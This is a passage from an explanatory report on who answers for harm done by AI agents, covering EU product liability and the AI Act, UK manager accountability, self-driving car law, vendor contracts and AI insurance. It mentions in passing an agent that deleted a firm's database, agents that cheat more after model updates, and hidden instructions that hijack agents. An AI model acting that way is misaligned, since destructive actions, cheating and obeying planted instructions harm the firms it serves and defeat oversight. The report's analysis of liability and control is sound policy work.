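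- the agent did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.

An agent that turns on a stranger's oven has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way. A court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. If similar rules had applied to Mobley's claim, Workday's refusal to share relevant evidence might have counted against the company, although a court could still have respected legal privilege.

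The directive places this liability on producers. The vendor counts as a manufacturer, and the model provider can also be liable if its model was a defective component. The retailer, as deployer, is normally not liable under the directive just for using the agent, but it can become liable if it presents the agent as its own product under its own name or substantially modifies it outside the vendor's control. Otherwise, the customer's claim against the retailer depends on national law, which usually requires the customer to prove fault.

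The directive does not cover most of the harms that business agents cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. It covers the owner of the burnt kitchen and a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi, but not a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused, a rejected job applicant, or a company like PocketOS that lost its business records.

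A vendor can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the vendor controlled the product. This restores part of the responsibility gap, but the vendor must prove the defence, and EU countries may restrict it. The vendor is also responsible for updates it controls, so it cannot avoid liability by showing that the agent was safe when first released.

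The new rules replace the 1985 ones on 9 December 2026, but products released before that date stay under the old rules. EU countries must write the directive into national law and have done so at different speeds. In a country that is late, an injured person generally cannot use the directive directly against a company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

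A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's proven fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. European claimants can therefore more easily claim against the company that made an agent than against the firm that decided what the agent could access.

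### How each rule changes what firms do

Economists compare liability rules by their effect on how careful a firm is each time it uses an agent and on how much it uses the agent. In the oven example, the serial-number check costs 5 cents per request and reduces the average cost of fires from 20 cents per request to 5.

| Rule | Retailer's cost per request without the check | Retailer's cost per request with the check |
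|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $0.20 in damages | $0.05 for the check |
| Strict liability | $0.20 in damages | $0.05 for the check and $0.05 in damages |

The retailer installs the check under either rule. Under negligence, it then pays nothing for the remaining fires, because it has taken reasonable care. Suppose the agent saves the retailer 8 cents per request compared with using staff. Under negligence, the retailer gains 3 cents per request after paying for the check, so it uses the agent. But the remaining fires cost customers an average of 5 cents per request, so the agent does more harm than good overall. Under strict liability, the retailer would have to pay for those fires and would lose 2 cents per request, so it would leave the job to its staff.

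Strict liability also depends less on what a court knows. To find the retailer negligent, a court has to learn that the serial-number check existed, what it cost and how many fires it would have prevented. If the court wrongly decides the check was unnecessary, other firms can leave it out without expecting to be held liable. Under strict liability, a firm pays for every fire, so it has a reason to install the check whatever a court thinks, and to look for better precautions nobody yet requires.

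Neither rule works well if victims rarely claim. If only one in five does, skipping the check costs the retailer an average of 4 cents in damages, less than the 5 cents it would pay for the check, so it would skip the check under either rule. Making evidence easier to obtain and letting victims sue together may therefore improve care as much as changing the rule would.

The main argument against strict liability is that it can discourage agents that are safer than the people they replace, but it need not put a robotaxi company with Waymo's crash record at a disadvantage. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.71 for Waymo. If each crash cost $100,000 and human drivers paid only for the half in which they were careless, they would pay about $196,000 per million miles. A company with Waymo's record would pay $71,000, even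 though it paid for every crash.

Under strict liability, a company whose cars were only 30% safer than human drivers would pay about $274,000 in damages. This is more than the drivers it replaced would have paid, even though its cars would prevent more than one injury crash per million miles. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying strict liability to human drivers as well, or by keeping the safer service under the negligence rule until its competitors also become strictly liable.

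## Duties that regulators place on firms and named managers

Liability law takes effect after an agent has done harm, and only if a victim can identify the right defendant and afford to sue. Regulators can decide in advance who has to test an agent, supervise it and report its failures, and can penalise a firm for neglecting those duties even if nobody has been hurt. The EU's AI Act divides the duties between the company that builds a system and the firm that uses it. British financial regulators also hold individual managers to account, and British law on self-driving cars makes one company responsible for how each car drives.

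### What the EU AI Act requires of vendors and deployers

Most of the AI Act's duties for business software apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as hiring and judging people's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

Suppose the kitchen retailer opens a warehouse in Germany and rents an agent that reads job applications and rejects unsuitable candidates. Under the Act, the vendor is the "provider" because it developed the agent and sells it under its own name, and the retailer is the "deployer". The company that trained the language model inside the agent has separate duties.

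The vendor must design the agent so that people can oversee it. Under Article 14, the people who supervise it must be able to

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop it, with a button or something similar.

The vendor can build these measures into the agent or tell the retailer what to arrange. It must also test the agent's accuracy and ensure that the agent records events automatically. Article 16, which EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, requires the vendor to put its name on the agent or its documentation, so an authority can find out who built the agent.

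The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the retailer's duties. The retailer must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the agent and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the agent, and tell applicants that they are subject to it. If the retailer has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the vendor and the authorities. The Act does not require anyone to approve each rejection, and the retailer can organise its own staff as it likes.

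This split roughly follows what each company can know. If the agent marks down every applicant with a career gap, the vendor could discover this by testing the agent on invented applications. The retailer could notice that almost nobody returning from parental leave gets an interview. Each has its own duty to check, so neither can excuse itself by blaming the other. But if both check properly and still miss the fault, neither has broken these rules, and the applicant has to rely on discrimination law.

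A deployer can also become a provider. If the retailer used a general office assistant to rank job applicants, it would change the assistant's purpose and take on all the design duties. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, then requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its product is not to become a high-risk system. A software company can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms, leaving the retailer with design duties that it probably cannot meet.

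The fine for breaching most of these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, so one with a turnover of €40 million would pay at most €1.2 million.

### The new dates

None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the amendment, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them.

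| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the law firm Cooley, the delay was mainly due to late technical standards. Without those standards, a vendor would have had to show, with no agreed test, that people could "effectively" oversee its agent.

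Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could release its hiring agent in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the new requirements. This exemption may not last long for language-model agents, because vendors often replace the underlying model. The amendment does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change. A new model probably should count, given how differently Google's two models behaved in Gray Swan's test. But a vendor that expects it to count has a reason to delay replacing a faulty model.

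### How well the Act fits agents

The Act classifies a system mainly by its use, and much less by how much the system can do by itself. Many of the agents in earlier sections therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

| What the agent does | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Screens job applicants | Yes |
| Decides on loans to individuals | Yes |
| Refuses claims for a private health insurer | Unclear, because the list names risk assessment and pricing but not claims |
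| Pays refunds, sets shop prices or trades securities | No |
| Changes a firm's live computer systems | Only as a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| Drives a taxi | Vehicle law applies instead of most of the Act |

This approach protects people who apply for a job or a loan, but the Act would impose few duties for an agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database, however much access the agent had. Under other EU law, trading agents have their own detailed standard, and consumer rules include equivalents of the CMA's rules on refunds. Two lighter duties also apply to the retailer's refund agent. Customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI, and the retailer must take measures to develop its staff's understanding of AI, though it need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

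Article 14 fits some agents poorly even where it applies. A supervisor can disregard a recommendation on a screen, but once an agent has emailed a rejection at 1:50 a.m., the supervisor can only reverse it. The Act requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's autonomy. A vendor could meet that requirement by holding rejections until the next afternoon, or argue that a stop button is enough. The delayed standards may settle which of these is acceptable.

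The amendment lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in a set of codes for the bodies that check systems before sale. This could help authorities find inspectors with the right expertise, but it adds no duty for a firm that runs an agent.

### Managers who must show reasonable steps

When a bank is fined, its shareholders bear the cost, while the manager who saved money by dropping human review may already have collected a bonus for it. The UK's Senior Managers regime addresses this by making named people accountable. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms.

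Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of the areas he or she is responsible for. To penalise a manager under the "duty of responsibility", the regulator must prove that

1. the firm broke a rule;
2. the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened; and
3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

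Suppose a bank's AI agent handles requests from borrowers who cannot make their payments, and an update makes it refuse people who qualify for help. Complaints triple in the second week, but the bank does not correct the agent until the twelfth week. The head of lending could defend her conduct in the first two weeks if she had asked for test results before the update and arranged for staff to check a sample of refusals. She would find it hard to defend her conduct in the next ten weeks if the complaints were in a weekly report that she did not read. If the fault had produced no complaints and staff had not found it by checking a sensible sample, the regulator might fine the bank but not her.

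In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB got enough assurance from its supplier about the supplier's readiness to run the system. The case involved ordinary software, but a manager who rents an agent from a vendor is in a similar position. The manager can start with the vendor's assurance that the agent works, but has to check the evidence for it.

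Even when a firm names a manager for each area, more than one may be responsible for the same AI agent. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects that widespread use of AI could engage the duties of many senior managers at once. In its view, a manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to the colleagues in charge of IT and risk. The head of lending therefore cannot leave an agent to those colleagues, but a regulator may have to work out which of several managers should have acted, and each may reasonably have thought that another was watching. Responsibility for trading software is assigned more precisely. The person who approves the release of an algorithm holds a certified role, and the firm must confirm every year that he or she is fit to do it.

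The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned the Mills Review of AI in consumer finance in January 2026. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, describes the review's central insight as a shift from AI that assists people to AI that they delegate to. It reports that the review expects this shift to put increasing pressure on the Senior Managers regime. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the regime will stay unchanged, but the firm's lawyers expect the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI.

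In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and its testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes the examples as help with applying the existing rules. But David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, argued that they reveal little about what the regulator expects, as Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports. In November, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms that their obligations for agents remain with the business and its senior managers.

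Rundle's complaint is partly justified, because a manager who does not know whether to check 50 refusals a week or 500 may check too few, or may refuse to deploy an agent that would have served customers better. But a fixed number would soon be wrong. Fifty checks a week may be plenty for an agent that handles 200 requests and far too few for one that handles 20,000. The vague standard also becomes stricter as firms learn more. Once it is widely known that a model update can change how often an agent cheats, a manager who skips the tests after an update will struggle to argue that this was reasonable.

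### US bank guidance and the gap for agents

American bank regulators have long supervised the models that banks use to approve loans or estimate losses. In 2011 they issued guidance on "model risk", the risk that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or misused. The guidance advised banks to have people who had not built a model check its assumptions and results.

On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced it, among them the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance still recommends testing, validation and clear responsibilities, but the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes deterministic, rule-based software that is not based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

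The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that estimates whether a borrower will default, but not a language-model agent that reads the application and approves the loan, or a simple program that approves every applicant above a certain income. It is not binding even where it applies, because the regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of agentic AI "in the near future".

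*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that banks still have to deal with the risks of tools the guidance leaves out. Tolomia (2026) cites a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, though so far mainly to find out what banks are doing.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, whatever the technology. The OCC (2026) gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach addresses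 the problem of agents more directly than the EU's list of uses does, because it takes into account what the software can do.

Under the OCC's supervisory framework, a bank may document what each agent is for, which data and systems it can use, what actions it can take and when a person must step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that the board and senior management may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use. These steps are optional because the framework creates no enforceable requirements, but they indicate what an examiner could ask about.

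It also covers only the banks that the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A small bank and a large one could therefore face different questions about the same agent.

### One company answers for the driving

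When the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 rules out such a prosecution for cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive itself legally, and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver, without anyone watching the road.

Every authorised car has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must show that it has the money and ability to meet its obligations, and it is responsible for how the car drives while the car is authorised. If the car runs red lights, the regulator can fine the company, order it to correct the software, or suspend the authorisation.

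While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding. The user must still stay fit to drive, insure the car and make sure children wear seat belts. If the car signals the user to take over, it must allow enough time, and the user becomes responsible again when that time runs out. A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

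The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, because Uber's car was a prototype that needed a person to watch it. The immunity depends on authorisation, so a company cannot sell a car that needs watching and then claim that nobody was responsible for watching it. Once a company has told the regulator that the car does not need watching, it also cannot use the person in the seat as a "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame. The scheme is still untested, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

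In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has allowed officers to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must pass the notice within 72 hours to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars.

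One illegal U-turn costs the company almost nothing, because the notice carries no fine. But the notices let the DMV count violations, and 40 notices for the same kind of turn at different junctions suggest a fault that the whole fleet shares. The DMV can then restrict or suspend the company's permit, which costs the company far more than 40 tickets would.

Making one company responsible works well for self-driving cars because passengers add almost nothing to the driving. It would work less well for a hiring agent, which can be fair at one firm and unfair at another because employers choose the job requirements, the settings and what happens to a rejected application. If only the vendor were responsible, employers would have little reason to use the agent carefully. The EU's division of responsibility suits such agents better, though it leads to more argument about which company failed.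 A single company could still be responsible for narrower products, such as a refund agent with settings that the retailer cannot change.

### What a firm has to record

All of these schemes depend on records, because a regulator has to reconstruct what the agent did before it can judge whether a manager took reasonable steps, or whether the vendor or the deployer was at fault. For a rejected job application, the regulator must be able to answer four questions from the record.

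| Question | What to keep | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Which version acted? | The model, instructions and settings in force at the time | Vendor |
| On what input? | The application and anything else the agent read | Deployer and vendor |
| With whose permission? | The agent's credential and limits, and the name of anyone who approved them or the decision | Deployer |
| Who was told? | Notices to the applicant, alerts to staff and reports to authorities, with their times | Deployer |

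A firm can easily lose track of which model version made a decision. Suppose an applicant complains in April about a rejection on 20 February, and the vendor replaced the model on 3 March. If the retailer reruns the application, the new model may accept it, and the retailer may wrongly conclude that nothing was wrong in February. Even the old model might give a different answer the second time, so the firm has to save the original output. The firm must also ensure that the agent does not have permission to edit the log.

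An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day produces about 1.8 million records in six months. At a tenth of a megabyte each, they take up about 180 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop and is cheap to store. Keeping them for only six months may not be enough, though. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 over job applications that went back to 2017. Data-protection law limits how long a firm can keep people's applications, but a firm could delete the personal details earlier and keep its records of versions, settings and approvals for years.

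Records become more useful when firms share the serious failures. Suppose a fault causes one serious incident in every 100,000 decisions, and each of a vendor's 50 clients makes 20,000 decisions a year. One client would see an incident about every five years and would probably treat it as bad luck, but the 50 clients together would see ten a year. Article 26 requires deployers to report serious incidents immediately to the vendor and then to the authorities, so either the vendor or the authorities could spot the pattern. The vendor, as provider, must generally report to the authorities within 15 days of learning of an incident, or within 10 if someone has died.

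Authorities can also ask firms for records. The 2026 amendment put the EU's AI Office in charge of most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. This would include many agents sold by the large AI companies. The office can inspect a firm's premises and order it to explain its system or preserve documents. National authorities oversee the other systems, including a hiring agent that a vendor has built on another company's model.

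### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull the taxi over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

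Another driver caused the first impact, but the dragging resulted from the taxi's own decision. Cruise had video of the dragging, and lawyers it later hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators the next day. Nobody mentioned it at those meetings. According to the lawyers, staff had meant to show the full video rather than describe the dragging, but a poor internet connection interfered at some of the meetings. The DMV said that it saw only the part up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road-safety regulator also left out the dragging.

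The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it found that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety, and financial penalties followed.

| Authority | Penalty | For |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
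| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report in a federal investigation |

These penalties add up to about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors spent on the business. Losing the permits did much more damage: Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and growing competition.

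Cruise had answered most of the four questions well. It knew which software was running and had recorded what the car's sensors detected, but it failed on the last question, who was told. A firm that expects a suspension if it reports a failure, and perhaps nothing if it doesn't, has a reason to conceal the failure unless the penalty for concealment is larger. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act therefore makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured.

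### When paperwork replaces control

Duties like these may produce documents instead of safer agents. A retailer could satisfy an inspector with a training certificate for each reviewer, even if the reviewers approve 240 cases a day without reading them. A bank manager who fears a personal fine may collect reports to prove she took reasonable steps, which leaves her less time to act on them. Ben Green's criticism of human oversight in government also applies to such documents. Knight Capital's annual review and signed certificate did not prevent its loss.

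The paperwork is also harder on small firms than on large ones. A large bank's lawyers may need a week to prepare ten documents for each agent, but a small firm facing the same work could drop a useful agent or, worse, use one without telling anybody.

The usual defense of record-keeping duties is that outsiders cannot check a firm's control of its agents without records. Cruise's video proved that its reports were incomplete. In the UnitedHealth case, the patients' lawyers are using internal documents to find out whether doctors or software made the decisions. If the law required no records, a careless firm would be better off keeping none.

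That reply is stronger for logs than for certificates. A log is a by-product of what the agent did, so the firm would have to falsify it to hide a failure. A policy or a signature shows only what someone intended or was willing to sign. Regulators can reduce the problem by asking for results. A bank, for example, could report that its reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, or that staff took four minutes to shut down every copy of an agent in a drill. California's driverless-car law contains a duty of this kind. When emergency officials order cars to avoid an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet away, and officials can time the response.

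## How vendor contracts and insurance divide the loss

A firm that has to compensate a victim can try to recover the money from its suppliers or its insurer. Suppose a fault in the retailer's support agent turns on ovens in 100 homes in one night, starting a fire in each that does $20,000 of damage. The owners sue the retailer and win $2 million. The retailer's share of that loss depends on its contract with the agent vendor and on its insurance policy.

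These private arrangements do not limit the owners' claims. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that contracts between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". An owner could also sue the vendor directly, even if the retailer has agreed to limit its own claims against the vendor.

### What model providers promise

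The vendor usually rents its model on the provider's standard terms. Three kinds of contract term matter most. A warranty is a promise about how the product will perform. An indemnity is a promise to pay claims that outsiders bring against the other party. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other.

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. In both, the "customer" is the company that rents the model, here the agent vendor.

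| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None on the model's output, which comes "as is" | The service will match its documentation |
| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims over its inputs or its breach of the usage rules | Claims over its applications, its content or its breach of the agreement |
| Cap on liability | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

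The providers' indemnities do not cover the retailer's kind of loss. A provider may pay if an agent copies someone's copyrighted text, but not if the agent causes a kitchen fire. Anthropic also excludes liability for lost profits and lost data, which are often the main losses when an agent deletes a database.

The caps limit both parties' liability, but they do not apply to the indemnities. Suppose an oven owner sues OpenAI over an agent that the vendor built on OpenAI's model. Under OpenAI's agreement, the vendor would have to cover OpenAI's costs without limit, but could normally recover no more than a year's fees from OpenAI for a faulty model.

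Usage rules require the customer to supervise the agent. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers who use OpenAI's own agents "responsible for actions they [the agents] take and content they share on your behalf" and require oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. Anthropic leaves the customer to decide where a person should review the output.

Audit rights are narrow. Once a year, OpenAI will give a customer a copy of an independent audit of its security controls, but the vendor would not learn from it how often the model picks the wrong oven. Anthropic can ask customers for information about how they use its models.

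The agent vendor can owe its clients more than it can recover from the model provider. Suppose it has 50 clients, each paying $100,000 a year, and pays the model provider $1 million. If a fault in the model harms every client and each claims a year's fees, the vendor owes $5 million and can recover at most $1 million. It may recover nothing, since the provider never promised that the model would make correct decisions.

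There is a reasonable case for caps. If one client in 200 suffered a $2 million loss each year, a vendor without a cap would have to add about $10,000 to every client's annual fee. Careful clients would then pay for careless ones that gave their agents too much access. But a $100,000 cap reduces the vendor's expected cost to $500 per client a year, so the vendor has much less reason to fix a search that confuses two customers. A better contract would raise the cap for faults in the vendor's design and leave the retailer to pay for losses caused by its own settings. Few deployers can negotiate such a contract. Even large companies report accepting terms from model providers that they would refuse from other suppliers, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

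### Who pays the $2 million

Suppose the vendor has broken its contract with the retailer, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at the annual fees of $100,000. The retailer pays the owners $2 million and recovers $100,000 from the vendor. If the retailer's insurance policy excludes losses caused by AI, the retailer bears the other $1.9 million.

Now suppose the policy covers the fires up to a limit of $1 million, with a $50,000 deductible, which is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first. The payments could run in this order:

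1. The vendor pays $100,000, leaving a loss of $1.9 million.
2. The retailer pays the $50,000 deductible.
3. The insurer pays the next $1 million.
4. The retailer pays the remaining $850,000.

The retailer bears $900,000 in total. Small differences in the policy's wording change the result.

| Insurance | Vendor pays | Insurer pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy excludes AI | $100,000 | $0 | $1,900,000 |
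| $1 million on top of the deductible | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |
| $1 million including the deductible | $100,000 | $950,000 | $950,000 |
| $1 million on top of the deductible, but the insurer keeps the vendor's payment | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |

The situation in the last row can arise because an insurer that pays a claim often takes over the policyholder's right to recover money from whoever caused the loss. Some policies and legal rules let the policyholder recover its own losses first, while others favour the insurer.

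These figures also depend on the whole night counting as one event under the policy. If each fire counted as a separate event, every $20,000 claim would fall below the $50,000 deductible and the insurer would pay nothing.

### What insurers now exclude

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers often covered the losses it caused without having priced them. The industry calls this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when ordinary policies turned out to cover hacking. Insurers responded by excluding hacking from those policies and selling separate cover for it.

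In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, "arising out of" generative AI. ISO's definition of generative AI includes models that learn from data and can create content or responses. It would probably include the retailer's language-model agent but not a program with fixed rules, so a retailer's cover for the same fire could depend on which kind of software it used.

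The exclusion can apply even if AI did only a small part of the work. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer may refuse to pay. The insurer W.R. Berkley filed broader wording that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a plaintiff could remove a firm's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint.

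Many insurers have prepared to use exclusions for generative AI. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state records of such exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them already in force. Because these records are regulatory filings rather than policies, they do not show how many firms have lost cover. AIG, for example, obtained permission to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so. Rosanes (2026) explains in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that other policies still do not mention AI, which leaves firms to argue about cover after a loss.

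ISO is also considering exclusions specifically for AI agents, according to CSIS. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that some insurers' filings already define generative AI to include autonomous agents.

### Policies written for agents

A few insurers and specialist firms now sell the cover that others are removing. CSIS describes several of these products. Armilla covers AI errors and poor performance up to $25 million per client. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, offers up to $50 million. Munich Re, a German insurer, agrees with its client on a target accuracy or error rate and pays if the AI misses the target.

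A buyer still has to check whose AI a policy covers. An AI extension from the insurer AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use someone else's service. Most firms that deploy agents use another company's model, so the extension would not cover them.

AIUC ties its insurance cover to a certificate called AIUC-1. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls, an annual audit and quarterly technical tests. The controls address risks such as unauthorised actions and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, says its certification involved more than 5,000 tests in which testers tried to make an agent fail. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC's prices are meant to reflect how safe an agent is.

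A certificate covers only the agent and settings that the auditors examined. The vendor chooses which agent to submit, and Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data the audit included. A retailer could rent a certified refund agent and then give it a payment credential with no limit.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated and often rated them too generously. AIUC's founders answer that lenient certificates would lose them money on the insurance. That depends on who pays the claims. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, cites reports that a licensed partner pays them while AIUC earns commission. If so, the partner would bear the direct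 losses from lenient certificates, though AIUC's reputation would suffer and it might lose the partner.

### Can insurers price these failures?

To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often claims will occur and how much they will cost. Suppose it has insured 100 retailers for two years and paid two claims. The chance that a retailer makes a claim in a given year could plausibly be from 0.12% to 3.6%. If each claim costs $1 million, the annual premium needed to cover claims is between about $1,200 and $36,000 per retailer. More years of data would narrow the range, but vendors may replace the model several times while the insurer collects them, and each new model may fail at a different rate.

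An insurer can test a refund agent on thousands of past requests, and the retailer's spending limits cap many of the possible losses. CSIS illustrates the uncertainty about cost with losses that range from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. That range exaggerates the uncertainty for a task-specific agent, because an insurer wouldn't use a copyright case about training a model to price cover for a refund agent. Munich Re has sold cover based on measured performance since 2018. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers can price AI safety in general but accept that such narrow guarantees can work.

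A fault that hits many clients at once is harder to insure. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of claiming the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, its annual payout will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the average payout is still $10 million a year, but the insurer will pay $1 billion in one year out of 100, on average.

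The insurer could spread its risk by choosing clients that use different models. With five models that fail independently and 200 clients on each, one fault would cost the insurer at most $200 million. The insurer could also cap its total payment for any one fault, but a $50 million cap shared among 1,000 firms would give each only $50,000. The firms would then lose most of the cover they had bought for such a fault.

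*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by AIUC with co-authors from other insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on data, standards and catastrophe models. It suggests that governments may have to cover the most extreme losses. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic. According to CSIS, they think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will develop, as one did for hacking.

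### Insurance as a private regulator

Insurance can make a firm less careful. Suppose the 100 fires have a 1% chance of happening each year, and a $5,000 annual check would halve that chance. Without insurance, the check saves the retailer an average of 0.5% × $1.9 million = $9,500 a year, so the retailer buys it. With the $1 million policy, the retailer bears only $900,000 of the loss. The check then saves it an average of $4,500 a year, which is less than the check costs, so the retailer drops it.

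The insurer can reverse this by offering a discount. The check reduces its expected claims by $5,000 a year, so any discount between $500 and $5,000 leaves both companies better off. But the insurer has to be able to verify that the retailer uses the check. Otherwise, it has to charge every firm the same premium, and careful firms get no discount.

Supporters of insurance as a regulator point to cases where insurers did verify precautions. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that fire insurance in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia rewarded safer building, and that AI insurance could do the same. Two of them co-founded AIUC and the third advises it. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with making it standard in the 2010s to require a second proof of identity at login (multi-factor authentication).

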